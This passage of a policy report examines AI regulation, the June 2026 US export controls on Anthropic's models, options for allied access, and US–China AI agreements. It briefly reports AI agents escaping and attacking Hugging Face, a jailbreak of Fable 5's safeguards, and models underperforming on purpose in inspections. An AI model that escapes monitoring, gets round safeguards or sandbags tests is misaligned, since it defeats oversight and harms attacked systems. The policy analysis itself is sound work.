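Under voluntary measures, the developer decides what to look for, who gets access and when to tell others, and a company that suffers a break-in has no say. Hugging Face had to detect and investigate the attack itself, and it did not learn who was responsible until OpenAI came forward. Binding rules would also keep a cautious developer from falling behind less careful competitors. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause testing and releases, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Large companies may also favour regulation that smaller rivals would struggle to afford,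 so their support is not enough to show which rules are good.

People who think law is too slow can point to the EU, which had the strongest enforcement powers of any authority looking into the July incidents but had not opened formal proceedings more than four months later. The science of testing is also unsettled. Researchers told NPR that test results are a poor guide to how a model will behave outside the test, so a law that required one particular evaluation could soon require the wrong one.

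The argument about foreign rivals is based on cost. If American law required monitoring as costly as OpenAI's, a Chinese developer could train and test a comparable model without paying for such monitoring. The EU's rules avoid part of this problem because they apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, but they do little about a foreign model that its developer keeps in-house.

These objections count most against detailed technical rules. They are weaker against a duty to record tests, monitor for escapes and report every escape promptly, because regulators would not need to predict what a model will do and reporting would cost little. Monitoring would cost more, but without it developers may not learn of an escape until a victim notices. For this duty to work, legislators would need to define an escape as any unauthorised contact with an outside system. Under that definition,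 OpenAI would have had an escape to report in May.

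## Export controls and foreign defenders' access

The US government has once used export controls to take frontier models away from their users. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, and Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later. Commerce had applied export law to models that customers use without receiving a copy, and foreign governments had learned that their defenders could lose access to an American model overnight.

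### From chips to model weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences to export certain goods, software and technology. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person (someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident) inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A company may therefore need a licence to let one of its own foreign engineers read a controlled design.

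From October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule created a category, 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days of continuous running to do that many.

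A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed a compute threshold. But compute measures the size of the run, and a smaller model trained mainly on security work could be better at hacking than a larger one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the formal rescission came only in November 2026, and that nobody had ever enforced the rule. Many accounts treat the rule as dead from May 2025, but the control on closed weights was still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June. Commerce relied on other powers. The old control would have been a poor fit anyway, because someone who sends questions to Fable 5 never receives its weights.

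### The letter of 12 June

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

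Commerce cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries. Reuters reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave this risk as his reason, with China and Russia among the countries of concern, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

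Mayer Brown accepts that the fear had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the regulation concerns particular countries. Nobody had used it before to require a licence for foreigners everywhere, whatever their purpose, including a nurse in Canada who used Fable 5 to write a letter.

The strength of the legal case depends on what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit, because they are technology that someone can hand over. But a control on weights alone would have left ordinary users unaffected and mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

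Commerce could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some software for cyberattacks, so a working exploit might qualify. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

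The claim that any use of a model over the internet is an export is much weaker. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend BIS's authority to remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

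Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also argues that the novelty lies in applying export controls to a service. The US government's power to control intangible code has been settled since the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. But the export rules assume that one party transfers an identifiable item to another, and Fable 5 was a service that customers could call at any time from almost anywhere.

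Commerce has since applied a similar theory to chips. Its November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law.

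The November rule may slow Chinese developers who train models on rented machines abroad, but it does not regulate who may use an American model. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also removes category 4E091. That category, which was written for model weights, ended on 19 November, but BIS still has the powers behind the June letter and could send another to any developer without warning.

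### Eighteen days without the models

The directive depended on users' nationality, but an internet address shows only roughly where they are. A French engineer in Chicago needed a licence while an American in Paris did not, and both might use the same company account. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by turning the models off for every customer. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

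On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. His second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex. American employees of these institutions had never needed a licence. Now their foreign colleagues didn't need one either, so Anthropic could serve a whole institution without checking employees' nationality. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

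The second letter did not help foreign organisations or mention Fable 5. Lutnick credited "significant progress" in daily talks and noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users abroad regained access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards.

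Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that Fable 5 was integral to its platform and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, which may have left the court with no order to strike down. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty about whether BIS has the authority to issue it.

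### Licensing after a promise not to license

Ten days before the letter, Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the administration then bypassed its own order and used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

The two documents probably do not conflict in law. The disclaimer limits what the order's section on review authorises, but it does not forbid officials to use powers that Congress gave them in other laws. Commerce cited the 2018 Act and its regulations, not the order. It also required a licence only for export, not for release, so Anthropic could have kept serving Americans without a licence if it had been able to identify foreign users.

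In practice the letter worked like the licensing scheme that Trump had disclaimed, because Anthropic could not release the model to Americans alone. But it lacked the usual features of such a scheme, such as published criteria. Just Security suggests this could happen again because an administration that refuses to consider broader AI safety rules may have no tool except a private, one-off letter when a particular model alarms it.

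### The case for the directive and the objections

David Sacks, the former AI czar, defended the directive. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and called the export control a last resort. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

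Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew of them and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the same problem. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. She called the directive an "own goal" for national defence.

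In mid-June, outsiders lacked the information to tell which account was right. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argues in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* for independent testing instead of relying on companies' own posts. An independent tester could have tried the same jailbreak on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and compared the results within days.

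Even on Sacks's account, nationality was the wrong thing to regulate. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and a Russian intelligence officer would have hidden his identity. The directive removed the danger only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written and so shut the models down completely. An order to withdraw Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed its safeguards would have fit the stated problem better, but it is unclear whether any law gave the government that power.

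Sacks's account also does not easily explain why the directive included Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected users. Its withdrawal affected defenders most. Critics quoted by IAPP wrote that the government had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) likewise concludes that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them.

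Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut its ties with Anthropic. The security concern could still have been valid. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had written that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, but he wanted those decisions to be based on outside assessment and protected against political favouritism.

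Foreign governments cared less about whether the jailbreak was serious than about how easily they had lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the directive as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. He is probably right about the intention, because the directive shut out Americans too. But a hospital that depends on a model has the same problem when it loses access, whether or not Washington intended to cut it off.

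Several analysts expected the directive to help China. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that excessive controls cost American companies the revenue they need to develop new products, and encourage customers to accept inferior alternatives. The Peterson Institute makes a similar case in *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Stefanie Kam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore thought that American companies could adapt to a narrow directive, but that a sweeping one risked pushing innovation abroad (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026).

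### What controls on encryption and GPS achieved

In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating in secret. The policy failed as researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code and industry objected, and by 2000 the government had dismantled most of the restrictions. In Lawfare, Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls likewise cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that Washington should regulate AI at home.

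The comparison fits open-weight models well because anyone can copy them almost for free. It fits Mythos 5 less well because nobody can quickly rebuild a closed model from a published paper, so a control on it can hold until a rival catches up. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that such controls may eventually fail but point out that they fail slowly, and a country without access is exposed in the meantime.

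Those months are also the head start that controlled release is supposed to give defenders. A control based on nationality gives that head start only to defenders in the United States. The people who maintain a Polish railway's signalling software or an Indian bank's payment system have to wait for a substitute, just as attackers do.

An effective control can lead other countries to build their own version of a technology, as happened with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Other powers could not reproduce GPS from published research, so Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Europe did this despite decades of alliance with the United States, because it could not be certain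 that the signal would always be available.

Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem of trust is worse for AI than for satellite navigation, since private companies control the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. An alternative is also harder to build. A country that has launched its satellites can keep using them for years, but the hardware and energy cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that built one competitive model would pay several times as much for the next. Most countries that lose trust in American models are therefore more likely to adopt Chinese open-weight ones than to build an AI equivalent of Galileo.

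### How defenders abroad get access

Foreign defenders have not needed an American licence since 30 June, but they still need a developer's approval. Anthropic had opened Glasswing to more organisations abroad ten days before the directive, and OpenAI takes applications through Trusted Access for Cyber. Neither programme guarantees continued access, and Anthropic's AWS GovCloud route is only for American government work.

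The US government is also concerned about whom the companies choose. Semafor reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. According to reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. A South Korean network operator may then have to satisfy both a US developer and US officials, neither of whom has published criteria for approval.

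Anthropic gives Chinese companies no access. Like other defenders without access, they still benefit from repairs to widely used software. But those repairs don't cover local software, such as a national tax system or the controls of a particular dam, so someone with a capable model has to examine that code.

Even an approved national cyber agency must send the code of a power grid's software to a server run by an American company or its cloud provider before an American model can examine it. The model's reply may then list unrepaired flaws in that software. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the centre of a global network can watch the traffic as well as cut it off. An agency may reasonably use such a model on open-source code, where secrecy matters less, and withhold the code of its own systems.

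Close ties to American AI companies do little to protect a country's users from losing access, as Britain's experience shows. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models before release, and Google DeepMind was founded in London. British customers still lost Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else, because AISI's agreements allow it to evaluate models but don't guarantee access for British hospitals or water companies.

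### Options for countries without a frontier developer

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other state is on a credible path to an independent frontier model. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer.

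Matching last year's best model costs much less than training this year's. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so after a year it has fallen to 35 per cent of its earlier level. If the cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.4 to 3.5 times in that year, matching last year's best model costs about 10 to 15 per cent as much as training this year's. This estimate leaves out salaries and know-how, and money alone may not buy the know-how. On AISI's February trend, the newest models could also handle hacking tasks almost six times as long as those last year's models could.

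Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend combining several cheaper measures. One is to negotiate guarantees of access, as governments do for energy and defence supplies. A guarantee might include published criteria for restricting access, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends. Negotiating one costs little, but the United States may ask for something in return, such as limits on technology cooperation with China.

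The United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind in exchange for American chips and a large AI campus. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule still imposed a new licence requirement on advanced chips sent there, except for transactions that involve only approved organisations. The agreement did not prevent the United States from changing the terms, though it may have secured that exception.

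Hosting a model domestically protects a country from suddenly losing access and keeps sensitive code within its borders. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the large cluster, one installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more. The country would still depend on imported chips, but losing that supply would matter only when it next needed hardware, whereas access to a model hosted abroad can end in a day.

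If a country hosts its own model, only open weights are safe from being withdrawn. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as it can cut off access to a model. They also want critical organisations to practise switching to the stored model. Using two American suppliers would not be enough protection, since one export order could cover both.

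Open weights also have risks as a fallback. Kimi K3's poor results on browser exploits suggest that they would be weakest at identifying which flaws are really dangerous. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models, perhaps after someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

The United States might also restrict the use of Chinese weights. When reports of this appeared in July, companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and Mozilla published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. In a separate letter, the Little Tech Association, a start-up group, proposed distinguishing between services operated by a foreign adversary and published weights run locally. This distinction seems sensible, because a local copy does not have to send data abroad. The weights could still contain a hidden backdoor, which the user would have to test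 for.

Small countries could share the cost. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre alone has some 550,000. Countries that share machines would also have to agree on who gets to use them first, which could be difficult if several are under attack at once.

| Option | Cost | Protects against | Main weakness |
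|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantees | Little money, but possible political concessions | Sudden or unexplained withdrawal | The producing state can change its mind |
| Hosting models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal, and foreign access to sensitive data | Imported chips; needs a model that nobody can withdraw |
| Stored open-weight models | The weights are free; running a large one takes at least dozens of chips | Withdrawal of closed models | Weaker at exploits; future versions may not be published |
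| Pooled regional computing | Up to hundreds of billions of euros in the EU's case | Lack of scale in small countries | Imported chips, high energy prices and competing claims in a crisis |
| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use the models available | Trained people may leave for better-paid jobs abroad |
| Training a frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising each year | Dependence on foreign models | Out of reach for nearly every country |

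Stored open weights and people who can use them look like the best place to start for a country with little money, because both remain useful whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which patches to install first, does not need the strongest model. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn against neglecting ordinary security. They think a pound spent protecting critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more safety today than a pound spent training a model.

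Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, so the loss of access in June 2026 may not have been an aberration. The evidence on the other side is that access returned within weeks and that American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. The United States takes a similar precaution itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

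Washington could reduce the harm to allies without giving up its power to control exports. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control based on technical criteria, using an existing temporary category for new technologies. BIS could exempt allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders from such a control from the start. Anthropic could not check the nationality of every Fable 5 user in an afternoon, but it had selected the users of Mythos 5 individually. With a list of exempt defenders agreed in advance, Anthropic could have kept serving them while the argument over Fable 5's safeguards continued.

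## Agreements between states

The United States cannot use export controls to stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model as capable as the American ones. It would need an agreement to do that, and agreements about hacking differ in how much governments must reveal. A government reveals nothing by promising not to attack hospitals. It reveals an embarrassing failure if it warns others that a model has escaped, and it reveals what a model can do if it takes part in a joint test. It would have to let foreigners check its data centres to prove that it was respecting a limit on training. States have made several agreements that require little disclosure, but none on AI that requires inspection.

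### Norms and criminal law

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave online. One is that states should not carry out or knowingly support hacking that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law. Another is that they should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies.

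On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, which are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others.

The norms apply to what states do, so an attack on a power grid breaks them whether a person or an AI model carries it out. They do not limit which models anyone may build. Under one norm, states should prevent the spread of "malicious" hacking tools, but a general-purpose model is hard to describe that way. The norm on reporting flaws also lets governments keep some secret. The United States decides case by case which flaws to disclose, through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Since 2021 China has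 required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. This may speed up repairs, but it also gives a state that hacks other countries early knowledge of the flaws.

In July 2025, UN members agreed to replace their temporary working group on cybersecurity with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, from 2026. It can discuss AI, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

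Cybercrime treaties are binding, but they are aimed at criminals. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention of 2001, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China or Russia. Members must make hacking a crime and help one another collect evidence. Article 6 also requires them to punish people who make or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for such crimes, intending it to be used for them. The article exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. Claude or GPT-6 Astra would not fit Article 6's description of such a program, but a copy of an open-weight model that a criminal retrained for break-ins and sold to other criminals probably would.

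The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty with a similar offence, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. China, Russia, Britain and the European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It takes effect only after 40 ratifications. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose it because they think governments could use its evidence-sharing powers against critics and prosecute honest security researchers. Both treaties depend on national police and courts, which can do little about a hacker whose own government protects or employs him.

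### Export lists and the trade in hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement comes closer to controlling the technology itself. Its 42 member countries, which include Russia but not China, coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software". Many exploits meet their definition, which covers software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

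Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of products specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and of the technology for developing it, but not of the intrusion software itself. Security researchers objected that they send such technology whenever they explain a serious flaw to a colleague abroad. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. A researcher in France can therefore send a working demonstration of a flaw to an American maintainer who will repair it, but the exemption would not cover selling the same file to a broker.

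Mythos 5 and Astra probably fall outside the Wassenaar control because their developers did not specially design them to produce exploits. GPT-6 Cyber is a harder case because of its extra security training, though OpenAI could argue that it designed the model for defence. Even a model covered by the control would be exempt if released as a free download, because the Wassenaar lists exclude software in the public domain. Such a release cannot be reversed. Members apply the lists through their own laws and make their own licensing decisions. They can change the lists only by consensus, so Russia can veto any change.

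Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools and services. About two dozen states have since endorsed a voluntary code of practice, published in April 2025, on regulating this market and using such tools lawfully and under supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell some customers access to models that can do part of what these companies offer. The code's provisions on who the buyers are and who supervises them would also suit Daybreak Red or Mythos, but states are not bound by the code, and its drafters were thinking of spyware.

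| Instrument | Does it reach an AI model? | Who has joined | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms (2015) | Only a state's use of it | All UN members, by consensus | None |
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Its use in crime, and tools made mainly for crime | About 80 countries, without China and Russia | National police and courts |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Much the same | Signed by China, Russia, Britain and the EU, but not at Hanoi by the United States | National police and courts, once in force |
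| Wassenaar control (2013) | Possibly a closed model built for hacking; not published weights | 42 countries, including the United States and Russia, without China | Each member's export law |
| Pall Mall code (2025) | Possibly, if a company sells it for break-ins | About two dozen states, without China and Russia | None |

The UN Security Council could go further, because it can bind every member state. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council about AI on 23 September 2026, but a briefing creates no obligations. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He has been more willing to deal directly with Xi Jinping, China's leader.

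### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but issued no joint statement. They discussed it again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account.

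*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council called these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and scheduled the next exchange "in November 2026". According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text did not. The difference in terms probably has no practical effect, since Trump uses them interchangeably. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

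The published wording does not define "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators were short of time in September and left such details for November. They would need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to do so.

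US and Chinese leaders made several announcements about AI in November but gave few details. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would take place.

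Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements after the meeting. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

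Even if both sides kept this promise, it would do little to limit hacking. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025 would have satisfied a rule requiring human involvement, because people approved the main decisions while Claude did most of the work. Spying on companies also may not count as a major military operation.

It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced a meeting on that day. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen a week earlier, so either side could claim to have met the deadline. However, the two governments do not seem to have published a definition of an incident or named the offices that will run the channel. Trump and Xi could return to the matter at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected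 to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Why models are harder to check than missiles

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors could count the weapons. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads. They told each other where their missiles were, monitored each other by satellite and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. If a country put extra warheads in ten of its 100 declared silos, inspectors who opened 18 silos at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

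If the United States and China agreed not to use models above a certain level of hacking ability for attacks, inspectors would first have to find the models. A model's weights are a file that can be copied without removing the original. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 19 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. A government could declare one copy and hide another, and inspectors would have no list of sites to choose from, as they do with missile silos.

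The inspectors would then have to test the declared copy. The host government may object, because they could collect the model's answers to train a rival or use the model to find flaws in the host's software. The inspectors may also be reluctant to show their best tests, because these would reveal what they consider dangerous. A low score would be weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities, since it might be underperforming on purpose or might perform better with a better harness.

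Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not show how a country used it. A security team and an intelligence service may both ask the model to find a flaw in the same router and write an exploit. They differ in what they do next, and the intelligence service keeps that secret. Satellite images that would reveal a new missile silo do not show what a data centre is computing.

Investigators might notice a violation only after an attack, and they would still have to find out who was responsible. Anthropic took about two months to publish its findings on GTG-1002, although it had records of the attackers' requests to its model. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has such records. An escaped model could also launch an attack from a country whose government knew nothing about it.

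The closest precedent may be the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In biology, as in software security, much of the same knowledge is used for both protection and attack. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. An agreement on AI and hacking could still influence governments that want to comply, but without some form of inspection it would do little to reassure governments that suspect one another.

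### Limits on targets and incident hotlines

The easiest promises for states to make are about which targets they will not attack. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017, under which states would stop attacking critical infrastructure and technology companies and would report software flaws instead of stockpiling them. A limit on targets applies to every tool, so AI progress does not make it obsolete, and it requires no access to anyone's models. In *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argued against such treaties on the grounds that states could not verify one another's compliance and that the United States would have to give up hacking operations it values without knowing whether others were keeping their promises.

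In a September 2015 deal, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. The security company FireEye saw fewer break-ins by China-based groups, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the deal's terms. This case seems to support Goldsmith's doubts, though a promise that holds for a year or two might still give defenders useful time to catch up on repairs.

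A hotline requires slightly more disclosure because, to use it, a government has to admit that something has gone wrong. The Straits Times quotes Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a hotline would be "a step in the right direction". He was thinking of a case where an AI agent accidentally enters sensitive American or Chinese systems and the other government might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

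The July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a hotline between governments could provide answers only as quickly as developers detect their own models' attacks and report them to officials. OpenAI took eleven days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese power company that called Washington on the second day, American officials could have said only that they had not ordered an attack, and they would have had no evidence for this until ten days later.

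Hotlines also fail when one side does not want to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could use a hotline to lie, blaming an escaped model for an operation it had ordered. To be believed, a government would have to hand over logs of what the model did, which might reveal a good deal about how the model works.

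These weaknesses limit what a hotline can do, but it costs little and requires neither side to give up a capability. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, supports mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Aviation rules require the country where an aircraft crashes to notify the countries where it was registered and manufactured. An AI system's escape is easier to hide than a crash, because the developer may be the only one who knows about it. Washington and Beijing could start by defining an incident narrowly, as unauthorised contact by an AI system under test with a computer in the other country.

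### Notice of releases and shared tests

Governments could also tell each other when a powerful model is about to be released. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Notice of a model release would instead give the other country's defenders time to prepare. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the US–China dialogue to discuss what developers must do before a release. Notifying the other government would be one of the least demanding duties to add.

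Even informal notice of a release can help. Woodward and Rogoyski record that Moonshot presented Kimi K3 eleven days before it planned to release the weights, which gave the British and American institutes time to publish their joint assessment first. Developers of closed models may be less willing to announce their plans, because competitors would learn of them too. Notice of releases would also not cover models that developers use only internally, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

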